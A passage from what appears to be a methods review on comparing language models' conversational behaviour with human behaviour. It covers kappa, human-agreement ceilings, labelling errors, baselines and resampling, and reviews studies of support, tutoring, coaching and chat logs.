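Researchers might hope to recover human variety by combining several models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven companies on sentence pairs that each had 100 human labels. An "error" here means departing from the human majority. If k judges make errors with an average correlation φ, their votes carry about as much information as

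effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 2.18. Simulated panels of ten people had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three datasets.

On one of the datasets, all nine models agreed with each other on 319 of 1,000 pairs, but disagreed with the human majority on 9.1% of those. Disagreement among the models had a correlation of only 0.30 with disagreement among people, so a split among models is a weak sign that people would split.

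Models can learn to reproduce human disagreement more closely. Lyu and colleagues trained a small add-on that adjusts a model's internal activity without changing its original weights. With Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the average Jensen-Shannon distance from human ratings from 0.565 to 0.352 across 14 tests. (They use natural logarithms, so the largest possible distance is about 0.83.) The model also agreed more with the human consensus, as its correlation with average human scores rose from 0.449 to 0.579.

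### The human ceiling

If people often disagree, a kappa of 0.64 between a model and a person may be as good as anyone could expect. The *human ceiling* is the score people get against one another on the same situations. Different ways of calculating it give different answers.

The *pairwise* method compares every pair of people and averages the results. The *held-out rater* method compares each person in turn with the *pooled label* of everyone else, such as their majority choice. A pooled label is less noisy than one person's choice, so scores against it are usually higher. The table shows observed agreement for the earlier example, with kappa in brackets.

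| Compared with | A person | Majority chooser | Faithful simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other person | 0.82 (0.64) | 0.90 (0.80) | 0.82 (0.64) |
| The majority of many others | 0.90 (0.80) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.90 (0.80) |

A fair comparison uses scores from the same row, so that the simulator and people are scored against the same reference. If a researcher scores the faithful simulator against the majority but scores people against one another, the simulator gets a kappa of 0.80 and people get 0.64. The simulator then appears better than people, although it behaves exactly like a randomly chosen person.

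This difference is just as large in real data. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored 168 images, and the weighted kappa between pairs of them averaged 0.531. An automated judge's kappa was between 0.532 and 0.581 against the individuals but 0.729 against their majority. The paper also correlates each person's scores with the mean of the other three (0.587 to 0.657) and the judge's scores with the mean of all four (0.698). The judge's lead is much smaller on this measure, and the comparison still slightly favours the judge because a mean of four people is less noisy than a mean of three.

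In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models judge scientific figures, the model came within one point of the mean human rating 93.4% of the time, while two people came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. The paper rightly warns against calling the model superhuman on this basis.

Another mistake is to compare a person with a pooled label that includes that person's own vote. In the earlier example, someone agrees with the majority of a three-person panel 91% of the time if they belong to it, but 88% of the time if they don't. *SpeechCritic* (2026) acknowledges this bias in its own human agreement figure, which it therefore calls a "reference" instead of a ceiling.

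Even a correctly calculated ceiling is not a true upper limit, since the majority chooser scores higher than people in both rows of the table. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates an upper bound by comparing individual responses with the pooled ones, but notes that models may exceed it. A model that does so may only be picking the common answer more consistently than a typical person does.

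A very low ceiling is harder to interpret. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) found a kappa of 0.17 between human readers and concluded that no judge can be validated against "a reference that does not exist". That is right for single labels but too strong as a general rule. If people split 60 to 40 between two options in every situation, and each option is the majority choice in half of the situations, the expected kappa between two people is only 0.04. With enough people per situation, a researcher could still measure those splits precisely and test whether a model reproduces them. With only a handful of readers, a researcher can't tell whether a low kappa comes from stable splits like these or from careless labelling.

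### When pooled labels flatter a model

The choice of ceiling can reverse a study's conclusion. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examines three collections of software-related text or code that both people and models had rated. Earlier studies had compared the models with a pooled human rating, such as the mean or median. This paper uses the median throughout and measures agreement with a version of Krippendorff's alpha that gives partial credit for near misses.

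In one collection, six people rated 400 messages in which programmers describe a change to their code. For half of the messages, their ratings of how well the message explained the reason for the change differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. On these contested messages, GPT-4 scored 0.63 against the pooled rating, while people scored 0.40 against one another. But when the researchers compared each person with the pooled rating of the other five, people scored 0.57. GPT-4's lead fell from 0.24 to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 still led by 0.07 when the researchers compared it with individual raters.

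A matched ceiling, which compares both the model and held-out people with a pooled rating, doesn't remove every bias. In another collection, three people rated summaries of computer code. For some summaries, all three gave different scores for how well the code was covered. On these, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with a pooled rating was 0.45 for one programming language and 0.41 for another, while agreement for held-out people was close to 0. The model's lead was 0.43 in both languages.

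The researchers chose the contested summaries because these particular raters disagreed about them, which guarantees that the same raters will score badly against one another. This puts the raters at an unfair disadvantage in any comparison with a model that played no part in the selection.

To test this explanation, He and colleagues replaced the model with one of the human raters and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. This human judge "beat" the human raters by 0.48 and 0.39 in the two languages, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. GPT-4-turbo's original lead was therefore not evidence that it judged difficult cases better than people.

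Selecting messages on which people agree also inflates human scores. On messages that all six people rated identically, human agreement is perfect by definition. When the researchers instead used only five raters to identify unanimous messages, the sixth scored 0.93 on one question and 0.76 on the other. GPT-4 was still significantly worse on both.

Across all items, the best model from each original study scored below the matched human ceiling in all nine comparisons, though the gap was not significant for code readability. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve on the older ones. The models were rating software, and their ability to choose the right behaviour in a conversation could be quite different.

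As a single summary number, He and colleagues propose *Human-Ceiling Agreement*, which measures how far a model's ratings are from individual people's ratings. A scorer that draws ratings at random from the overall human distribution gets 0, and people get 1. Items count for more when people's ratings are much closer to one another than to the random scorer's. For example, if all five scores are equally common overall, an item with human ratings of 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, and one with ratings of 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67. An item with ratings of 1, 3 and 5 has no weight, because those ratings are further from one another than from the random scorer's.

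This reduces the influence of contested items, but it also makes the score a poor measure of whether a model reproduces human splits. The score still favours the majority choice. If we count a match as a distance of 0 and a mismatch as 1, the faithful simulator from the earlier example scores 1 and the majority chooser scores 1.25. He et al. warn that a score above 1 need not mean better judgement.

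### Agreement and quality

All these measures treat human choices as the standard, but people can agree with one another and still be wrong. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examined labels for whether a text is faithful to its source. A single unsupported claim should make a text unfaithful, but people tended to approve long texts that were mostly correct. An automated checker could therefore agree with them more often by overlooking the same errors.

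Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues tested this concern directly in *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026). Three trained people and five language models labelled 2,560 messages between teachers and an AI system, using 72 codes such as "grading" or "unit planning". A message could have several codes, so the researchers measured agreement with *Jaccard similarity*, the number of codes that both sides assigned divided by the number that either assigned. People averaged 0.52 with one another but only 0.30 with the models, so the models were clearly worse by the usual standard.

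An education researcher who had not taken part in the labelling then compared pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. In 515 comparisons between a person and a model, the researcher clearly preferred one set over the other, choosing the person's codes 265 times (51.5%) and the model's 250 times (48.5%). That difference is well within what chance would produce.

The results for individual codes help to explain the difference. The three people agreed fairly well on when to apply a code for English language skills. But when only the models or only the people had applied it, the reviewer approved 61% of the models' uses and 30% of the people's. The researchers think the people shared a habit of applying this code too narrowly. The models did much worse on other codes. For adapting support to pupils at different levels, the reviewer approved 27% of the models' contested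 uses and 86% of the people's. Most codes had few contested cases, so these percentages are rough.

One reply is that the reviewer's verdict is another human opinion. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a different expert might have sided with the human coders. A panel of reviewers would show how much the result depends on this one person, but the study would also need to measure how often the panel members agree with each other, to set a human ceiling.

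Low agreement with people still correctly identified the weakest models, even though it made the strongest ones look worse than they were. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o agreed least with people, and the reviewer preferred them to people in only 37.3% and 39.8% of clear comparisons, respectively, compared with 58.8% for Claude Opus 4.8.

Nakamura and colleagues give another reason not to count every mismatch as a model's mistake. In their political science tasks, recent models agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, and models disagreed most on the texts that people also disagreed about. They suggest using disagreement between models to find the texts that people should review. Kohli's results suggest that this would miss cases where the models all agree with one another but not with most people.

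Liu and colleagues' reviewer also had a written list of codes to apply. Ordinary conversations come with no such list, so a comparable test would show experts two possible next replies without revealing their source, or follow what happens to the user after each. A separate test of this kind is needed to find out whether the model or the people chose well, because agreement between them can only show that they behave alike.

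## Setting up a fair comparison

A comparison between a model and people is fair only if both respond to the same situations under the same conditions. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested people and 20 models on the same 960 questions about pictures. Thirteen models outscored people who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, but only six outscored people who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked. A conversation test would be unfair in a similar way if people saw a company's refund policy but the model's instructions didn't include it.

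### Recorded conversations and live ones

In a *fixed-context test*, the model receives a recorded conversation up to a certain turn and writes the next reply. *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) uses this design with 109 conversations in which annotators played both the user and an assistant that could call software functions. Each model reply has a human counterpart, so researchers can pair the labels of the two replies and calculate kappa.

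In a *free-running test*, the model conducts the whole conversation, usually with a simulated user or a software environment. Once the model chooses differently from the person, the two face different situations, so their later labels can no longer be paired.

This can happen almost immediately. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) interrupted coding agents partway through a task, rebuilt the exact state of their work, and let another model take over. When the switch came 30% of the way through, the new model's first action differed from the original one in 74 to 77% of cases. Some of this was noise, because even when a model resumed its own work at the setting meant to remove randomness, its first action differed in 6% of cases for one model and 35% for the other. The study compared exact commands, so two ways of writing the same search counted as different. Broader behaviour labels would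 probably diverge more slowly.

Fixed-context tests miss the consequences of a model's own choices. A model that asks no questions early on may have badly misunderstood the user by the fifth turn, but the human recordings won't contain that situation. Recorded turns can also inflate a model's scores on later turns because, as Alkhouli and colleagues warn, the model may imitate the earlier human replies. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that models can sometimes tell that someone else wrote "their" earlier turns, and may change their behaviour as a result.

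The choice of design can change which system looks best. *AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) tested how well assistants remembered facts about a simulated user, both in their own conversations and in recordings of GPT-4.1's conversations. Of ten ways of organising an assistant's memory, the one that did best in live conversations came fourth on the recordings. Rankings of eight language models changed less, though Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from third to fifth. Some scores were within a few thousandths of each other, so some of the changes in rank may be noise.

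Free-running tests capture these consequences, but they can't show whether a difference in the overall mix comes from the model's choices or from the situations it met. Researchers can restore the pairing by showing people the model's conversation up to some turn and asking what they would do next. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes another compromise for agents that operate phones. The test keeps the model's own reasoning in the history as long as the model's action matches the recorded one, and otherwise uses the recording.

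### Do recorded tests predict live behaviour?

Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, compared 100 language models in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Using 500 recorded attempts containing 10,388 actions, they calculated the probability each model gave to every action, given the history up to that point. They took logarithms, subtracted each model's average to remove differences in general confidence, and measured the distance between the resulting lists. Two models are close on this measure if they give relatively high probability to the same actions in the same situations.

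They then ran every model on 50 new tasks and compared the models' behaviour in four ways: the Jensen-Shannon distance between their distributions of action types, the number of edits needed to turn one model's sequence of actions into another's, which actions followed which, and whether two models took the same first action.

The five models most similar to a given model on the recordings also behaved more like it in live runs than the other models did. On average, they were closer to it by 0.52 standard deviations for the mix of actions, 0.88 for the whole sequence, 0.96 for consecutive pairs and 0.61 for the first move. Models with the most similar success rates also behaved alike, but the effect was smaller (0.30 to 0.74 standard deviations). In three other environments, the effect of similarity on the recordings was generally weaker, and it often predicted live behaviour no better than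 similarity in success rates.

In a check on eight models, the distances calculated from the recordings put the pairs in almost the same order as a direct measurement from live runs (rank correlation 0.95), but typically overstated the divergence by a factor of 7.5. The method also can't detect differences in situations missing from the recordings. Each model attempted each live task only once, so the study doesn't show how much a model's behaviour varies from run to run. Applying the method to people would be harder because they don't report probabilities, so researchers would need many human responses to each recorded situation.

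### Turning replies into labels

Researchers need a *codebook*, which defines each label and gives examples of what does and doesn't count. In *AI Annotation Orchestration*, Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote one for online maths tutoring and gave each of 1,881 tutor messages the single label that fitted best. Single labels are easy to tabulate, but if a message both praises a pupil and asks a question, the label records only one of the two.

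Alkhouli and colleagues allowed several labels per turn and counted a match if any of the model's labels was also a human label. This rule favours replies that combine many behaviours. Their automatic labeller made the rule more lenient by assigning too many labels. On the human replies, it found 90% of the labels annotators had given, but only 67% of the labels it assigned were correct.

Finer categories are more informative but harder to apply consistently. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a codebook for AI agents with 10 actions, such as planning, divided into 46 sub-actions and 120 detailed categories. On 90 passages, kappa between human annotators was 0.81 for actions, 0.44 for sub-actions and 0.27 for the detailed categories. At the most detailed level, the human ceiling is too low for a model's kappa to be very useful.

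Three language models applied the detailed categories to other passages and agreed with one another much better, at about 0.65. But on 36 passages that a person also labelled, their kappas with that person were only 0.27 to 0.33. A sample therefore still needs to be checked by hand, even when automatic labellers agree with one another.

Reviewers should not know who wrote the labels they check, and the models being tested should have no part in producing the reference labels. Ahtisham and colleagues met only the first condition. One researcher and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled all the messages, and a reviewer who didn't know who wrote each label settled the 501 disagreements, siding with Gemini in 53% of them. Nobody checked the labels on which the researcher and Gemini agreed. Gemini was also one of the three models the study then scored, so the reference labels probably favour it.

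### What labelling errors do to the scores

Suppose a model behaves exactly as people do: both ask a question in response to the same 30 of 100 messages and answer the other 70. The labeller gets a random 10% of labels wrong on each side, independently. The two labels for a message match if both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%), so observed agreement is 0.82. Each side appears to ask 27 + 7 = 34 questions, which makes chance agreement 0.55. Kappa is therefore 0.60, whereas it would be 1 without the labelling errors.

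The loss is worse for rare behaviours. If people and the model each ask only five questions, the same error rate reduces kappa to 0.25, because about two-thirds of the replies labelled as questions are really answers. The human ceiling also falls if the same labeller labels all the replies, which is a good reason to calculate both scores from the same kind of labels.

This calculation assumes the errors on the two sides are independent. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) adds a term for the extra agreement when a model and a person tend to give the same label, whether right or wrong. If a labeller misreads the same message in the same way on both sides, its errors can raise agreement.

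Labelling errors that favour one label distort the overall mix. Suppose people and a model each ask 30 questions in 100 replies, but the labeller mistakes a tenth of the model's 70 answers for questions because they end with an offer such as "Would you like an example?" The model then appears to ask 37 questions, more than people do, when there is no real difference. If the model asks only 20 questions and the labeller mistakes an eighth of its 80 answers for questions, it appears to ask 30, which hides the real difference.

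A labeller with the same error rates on both sides will still shrink the difference between them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a labeller that catches 90% of true cases but also flags 30% of false ones. With this labeller, true shares of 40% and 60% would appear as 54% and 66%, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 12. The paper corrects the shares with the formula given earlier for classifier counts, using a human-labelled sample to estimate the two error rates. A precise correction needs a large sample. By the paper's variance formula, if the true share is 50%, 100 true and 100 false cases leave a margin of about nine percentage points either way for this labeller, however many replies it labels.

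Reusing one correction for every model is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied automatic judges that marked two models' answers to biology questions. One judge accepted correct answers 38 percentage points more often than wrong ones for one model, but only nine points more often for the other. On these questions, a shared correction gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Researchers should therefore check a separate sample for each model and another for the people.

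### Three baselines

The first baseline always chooses the most common behaviour. In Alkhouli and colleagues' test, the human reply gave information in 331 of 663 turns, so a model that always gave information would match the human behaviour 50% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73%, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%, barely better than this baseline. Llama did vary its behaviour, but it often called functions where people had given information or asked a question.

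Gonuguntla gives a more extreme example. One method used old records to predict whether a coding agent would succeed after a change of model, and it was right 97 to 100% of the time. Nearly every attempt failed, so a prediction of failure was almost always correct. The method missed all three successes and predicted two that didn't happen.

Like Model A, the *rate-matched random baseline* matches humans' overall mix of behaviours but ignores the situation. In Alkhouli and colleagues' test, it would score about 35% if it chose one label per turn in proportion to how common each label is. A model should beat both this baseline and one that always chooses the most common behaviour, since either can score higher, depending on the measure.

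The third baseline shuffles a model's labels only among situations of the same task type. Suppose people respond with a question to 40 of 50 coding requests and 5 of 50 factual queries. A model asks questions at the same two rates but chooses at random within each type. It agrees with people on 68% of the coding requests and 82% of the factual queries, or 75% overall. Ordinary chance agreement is 0.505, so kappa is 0.49, even though the model uses no information about a message except its type.

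Replacing ordinary chance agreement with the 0.75 removes this advantage. A second model with the same rates that agrees with people on 85% of messages has an ordinary kappa of 0.70, but its score within task types is (0.85 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.40. It does distinguish between messages of the same type, but much of its ordinary kappa came from telling coding requests and factual queries apart.

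A comparison of overall mixes can also mislead when agents work on different types of task. Gao and colleagues labelled 100 runs from each of three agents. The Jensen-Shannon distances between agents were 0.15 to 0.24, well above the noise floor of 0.06 to 0.07, which is the typical distance between separate batches of an agent's own runs. But one agent was solving maths problems and the other two were repairing software, so the distances between agents combine differences in agent with differences in task. To separate them, researchers would have to run all three agents on the same tasks, as Fujikawa and colleagues did with their models.

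### Resampling whole conversations

Turns from the same conversation resemble one another, so treating them as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. Suppose a test has 100 conversations of ten turns each, and the model's matches with people have a correlation of 0.2 between turns of the same conversation. By the formula used earlier for panels of judges, ten turns carry as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 3.6, independent turns. The full 1,000 turns then carry as much information as about 360 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 1.7 times as wide as it would be if all the turns were independent.

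The *bootstrap* accounts for this without an estimate of the correlation. A program draws 100 conversations at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, keeps all the turns in each, and recalculates the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores give an approximate confidence interval. To compare two models on the same recordings, the program should draw the same conversations for both, so a hard conversation affects both scores. Fiedler also resamples the human-checked labels, because the error rates estimated from them are uncertain too.

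Gao and colleagues resampled whole runs to compare 16 successful and 16 failed attempts at software repairs. In the last three turns, the agent's reflections on its own work made up 9.5% of labels in failed runs and 2.8% in successful ones. The 95% interval for the difference was 1.2 to 12.2 percentage points, which is wide because the dataset's 2,289 labels came from only 32 runs. There was no clear difference over entire runs, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. A new set of runs would be a better test of the pattern.

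### Better totals without better selection

Researchers should publish the full table of human labels against model labels, preferably for each task type. Alkhouli and colleagues published tables of mismatches for four models but left out the diagonal, where the labels match. Readers can see which behaviours the models confused but can't calculate kappa or the recall for each behaviour.

The full table is especially useful when a developer reports that a new version is closer to the human mix. Suppose 30 of 100 messages are unclear, and people ask questions about only those 30. A model asks about only ten messages, eight of them unclear. The developer then adds an instruction to ask more often, and the model asks about 20 more messages at random. On average, about five of these will be unclear.

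Another developer lowers the model's *decision threshold* instead. The model scores each message by how unclear it seems, and asks a question if the score reaches the threshold. Suppose that with the lower threshold, the model also asks about the 20 messages with the next-highest scores, and ten of those are actually unclear.

| | Questions asked | About unclear messages | Total variation from human mix | Kappa |
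|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Told to ask more | 30 | 13 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Lower threshold | 30 | 18 | 0 | 0.43 |

Both changes make the overall mix perfect. The instruction lowers kappa because most of the added questions are unnecessary. The lower threshold raises kappa, but every message has the same score as before, so the model is no better at telling unclear messages from clear ones. Users may still benefit from the lower threshold, but the higher kappa isn't evidence of better judgement.

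To test for better judgement, researchers can compare versions of a model that ask the same number of questions. If the original model asks 30 questions once its threshold is lowered, and 18 of them are right, a retrained model that also asks 30 has to get more than 18 right. If a model doesn't provide scores, researchers can sample many replies to each message and use the share that are questions as that message's score.

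## Findings from support, teaching and coaching conversations

Few studies of conversation report both the overall mix of behaviours and item-level agreement. *Grounding Gaps*, by Shaikh and colleagues, is an early one that does, and it tested models from 2023. It used 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support chats, online English lessons, and chats in which one person tries to persuade another to give to charity. Whenever the supporter, teacher or persuader was due to speak, GPT-3.5 received the real conversation so far and wrote its own next message (the fixed-context design). GPT-4 then labelled the human and model messages for follow-up questions, clarifying questions and acknowledgements.

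| Setting and act | People | GPT-3.5 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support: follow-up | 27.9% | 10.8% | 0.12 |
| Support: acknowledgement | 12.9% | 1.1% | 0.03 |
| Support: clarification | 3.1% | 0% | 0 |
| Lessons: follow-up | 12.0% | 11.6% | 0.17 |
| Lessons: acknowledgement | 16.6% | 5.7% | 0.18 |
| Lessons: clarification | 3.8% | 0.6% | 0.00 |
| Persuasion: follow-up | 8.2% | 1.7% | 0.03 |
| Persuasion: acknowledgement | 6.1% | 1.8% | 0.26 |
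| Persuasion: clarification | 0.3% | 0% | 0 |

GPT-3.5 used almost every act too rarely. The exception was follow-up questions in lessons, where its rate was within half a percentage point of the teachers' but kappa was only 0.17. If that kappa covers all the turns together, the teacher and the model each asked a follow-up in about 12 of every 100 turns, but both did so in only about three. Chance alone would produce between one and two such overlaps. They differed in about 17 of every 100 turns, and nearly all of that is allocation disagreement.

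The highest kappa in the table, 0.26, is for an act that the model used less than a third as often as people did. That kappa is uncertain (95% interval about 0.09 to 0.42), but the nine rows would clearly rank differently by kappa than by how well the totals match.

Part of the gap in acknowledgement rates comes from how much humans and models put into one message. A message counted only if acknowledging was its sole purpose, so "I understand" followed by three sentences of advice did not count. In one support chat, someone was sad because their friends resented them for taking a new job. The human supporter said that sounded awkward and asked whether they were happy about the job, while GPT-3.5 said it understood and then gave advice.

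### How good is the human kappa?

GPT-3.5-instruct, which OpenAI trained with an older procedure, also came close to the human rate of follow-ups in the support chats. It asked them in 29.4% of turns, and people did so in 27.9%. Its kappa was 0.22, compared with 0.36 for people.

That human figure comes from people recruited for the study, not from the original supporters. Shaikh and colleagues showed people who described themselves as therapists or wellbeing counsellors 50 of the conversations up to some turn, and had two of them write the next message for each. They reasoned that comparing the model with the original supporters would be unfair, because the supporters might have known things that the model didn't.

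But the model's kappa measures its agreement with the original supporters, while the human kappa measures agreement between two newcomers. A comparable human ceiling would measure the newcomers' agreement with the original supporters, and it could be lower than 0.36. The researchers, however, call their figure a lower bound, because they expect that counsellors who had discussed how to work together would agree more.

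The sample is also small, at 50 conversations. The published kappa for follow-ups is exactly the value we would get if each side asked in 16 conversations and both asked in nine of the same ones. By the usual large-sample formula, its margin of error is nearly 0.3 either way, so the study can't show that people agree with each other more than GPT-3.5-instruct agreed with them. For clarifying questions, the human kappa is 0.48, which fits one side asking once, the other asking three times, and both asking in a single conversation. The paper warns that this value may be inflated.

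### What preference training and prompting changed

To find where the gap comes from, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, in two stages and tested ten saved versions from each. The first stage, which taught the model to imitate example answers, had no clear effect on its agreement with the human supporters. The second was *preference training*, in which the model learns from pairs of answers where one is marked as better. Agreement on all three acts fell during this stage (the correlations with training time were between −0.70 and −0.89).

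The preference data may partly explain this. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred answers and 18.4% of the rejected ones, so the training mildly discouraged asking. But that can't be the full explanation, because the model's acknowledgements became more common and still matched people less well.

| Support chats | Follow-ups | Kappa | Acknowledgements | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9% | 0.36 | 12.9% | 0.30 |
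| Mistral before preference training | 20.0% | 0.18 | 12.1% | 0.27 |
| Mistral after preference training | 16.0% | 0.15 | 19.1% | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.8% | 0.12 | 1.1% | 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5 told to use these acts | 42.3% | 0.26 | 2.5% | 0.05 |

Before preference training, Mistral was close to people on both measures for acknowledgements, which was rare in this study. Comparing only totals can miss a large drop in agreement. In another set of models, based on Llama 7B, one form of preference training lowered the rates of the three acts by an average of 7% relative to the version before it, but lowered the kappas by 39%. The rate of clarifying questions even moved closer to the human rate, rising from 2.2% to 2.6% of turns, while their kappa fell from 0.14 to 0.07.

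The last row of the table shows an attempt to improve GPT-3.5 with a prompt that told it to clarify, follow up and acknowledge like a trained therapist, without overdoing it. The model still asked follow-ups about one and a half times as often as people did. Shaikh and colleagues describe the improvement in agreement as minimal. That is fair for acknowledgements and clarifications, but it understates the change for follow-ups, where kappa doubled.

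The published rates and kappas imply that the model and the supporter both asked a follow-up question in the same turn about 5 times per 100 turns before the new prompt, and about 18 times after it. The prompt added about 32 questions per 100 turns and about 13 matches with the supporter's questions. If the model had placed the extra questions at random, they would have added only about eight matches. So the model had some ability to pick the turns that called for a question, but it rarely asked one before the new prompt. With the new prompt, about 24 of every 100 turns still had a question from the model but none from the supporter.

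### Logs of ordinary use

Support chats and lessons are a small part of what people use assistants for. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studies logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. It compares them with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person plays the assistant.

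In the logs, models asked for or offered a clarification in 2% of turns, the same rate as the people playing the assistant in MultiWOZ. The headline finding that models clarify a third as often as humans compares them with the users in the logs, who clarified in 6% of turns but have a different job from the assistant.

Other figures suggest that the models' 2% was not enough for the requests they received. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with models, compared with 3% with human assistants. Models gave much more than the user had asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. The researchers acknowledge that these comparisons are loose because the tasks differed. Users who had just corrected or rephrased something were more likely to do so again (30% in WildChat, compared with 12% at the start). An early misunderstanding may cause later ones, or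 some requests may be harder throughout.

Each logged request has only one reply, so the logs can't be used to calculate kappa between people and models. The team instead built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages. They trained a model to forecast, from the opening message alone, whether the user would later correct the assistant, ask for clarification, build on the answer or do none of these. They kept messages where the forecast was confident and right. A reply passes if it clarifies when the user later had trouble, asks a follow-up when the user later built on the answer, or does neither in the remaining cases.

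Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%. They passed 96% of the cases that called for no question and 2% of the cases that called for one. A program that never asks questions would score about the same, so the low average is due more to a fixed habit of not asking than to poor judgement about when to ask.

The test's labels are also a guess about what an assistant should do. In one message labelled as needing clarification, the user asks for a prediction of a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion. The request is clear enough, but the assistant lacks up-to-date information. Human replies to the same messages would show how often people ask for clarification. The researchers' remedy, which uses a forecast to tell the model when to ask, raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 54%. But they had chosen the test messages with a similar forecaster, so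 this result probably overstates how much the remedy would help elsewhere.

### Coaches who explain and models that instruct

More recent models show a similar gap when coaching people to use software. For *DIGITAL COACH*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) recorded 72 sessions in which experts taught novices to use programs such as Excel and Blender. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then wrote a replacement for each of the coach's remarks in 18 of the sessions. Direct instruction made up over 45% of every model's remarks, compared with 30% of the coaches'. Explanations made up under 12% of the models' remarks, compared with 20% of the coaches'. Giving the models a list of coaching methods with examples and asking them to pick the most suitable one barely changed this.

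The researchers then told each model which method the human coach had used at that point. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the six models, an automatic score for similarity to the coach's remark rose from 30.6 to 41.4 out of 100. Some of that rise is unsurprising, since the method is a clue to what the coach said. Software experts also ranked the remarks Gemini wrote with this hint above those it wrote without it, so Gemini was evidently better at carrying out a method than at choosing one.

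The study compares the mix of methods and the wording that models and coaches use, but gives no kappa for the choice of method. We therefore know that models explain too rarely, but not whether they explain in the same situations as a coach would.

In a live test, ten novices learned from Gemini 3 Flash. Their scores on a practical task rose by 32 percentage points on average, compared with 55 for those with human coaches. The choice of methods may have contributed to this gap. Across 30 sets of sessions, learners improved more when their coach spent more time diagnosing problems (a correlation of 0.69), but that figure pools human and model coaches, who differed in many other ways. The model couldn't draw on the learner's screen, as human coaches did in about a quarter of their remarks. It also often misread the screen or repeated an instruction that had just failed, and such errors would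 have led to bad teaching even with a perfect mix of methods.

### Preference and skill in emotional support

Research on emotional support has separated these two problems since 2024. In *Can Large Language Models Be Good Emotional Supporter?*, Dongjin Kang and colleagues distinguished *proficiency*, the ability to choose a suitable strategy, from *preference*, the tendency to favour some strategies regardless of the situation. Later studies usually measure proficiency with macro-F1 against the human supporter's choice. They measure preference with a bias score, which is lower when the model's choices are closer to an ideal pattern.

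Ordinary training on example conversations can improve item-level agreement but worsen distributional match. In *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) found that this training raised Llama 3.1 8B's macro-F1 from 0.298 to 0.303 but also raised its bias from 1.18 to 2.65. They argue that a model shown only one right answer per turn never learns why the alternatives were worse.

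The team's own method starts with 100 conversations and explores how each might have gone if the supporter had chosen differently at each turn. Another model scores the results, and the trained model learns from pairs of better and worse choices. This raised Llama's macro-F1 to 0.331 and lowered its bias to 1.11. The method usually improved both measures for other models too, but retraining all of Gemma 2 9B's weights raised its bias from 1.33 to 1.54 as well as its macro-F1 from 0.313 to 0.356.

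Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, sampled ten responses from a model to each conversation. Where at least one used the human supporter's strategy, training rewarded the model for being consistent. Where none did, it rewarded variety, in the hope that the model would stumble on a better choice. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of human support chats with eight strategies:

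| | Macro-F1 | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.076 | 2.34 |
| Prompt with two examples | 0.126 | 0.81 |
| Training on human conversations | 0.218 | 1.30 |
| The same, then standard reinforcement learning | 0.227 | 1.27 |
| The same, then the new method | 0.243 | 1.03 |

Llama with two examples had the lowest bias in the table, but it chose strategies no better than chance. Its average F1 across the eight strategies was 0.126. A rate-matched random baseline would be expected to average 0.125, because its expected F1 for each strategy equals that strategy's share, and the eight shares add up to 1. With a plain prompt, Llama was more one-sided and did worse than chance.

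The new method improves on standard reinforcement learning mainly by reducing bias. For Qwen2.5-7B, it cut bias from 1.73 to 1.12, while macro-F1 stayed at about 0.26. Scores from different papers are hard to compare. On another dataset that both teams used, Llama without extra training scored 0.298 in one paper and 0.068 in the other, partly because Zhao and colleagues merged the dataset's 16 strategies into eight, while Zhou and colleagues kept all 16.

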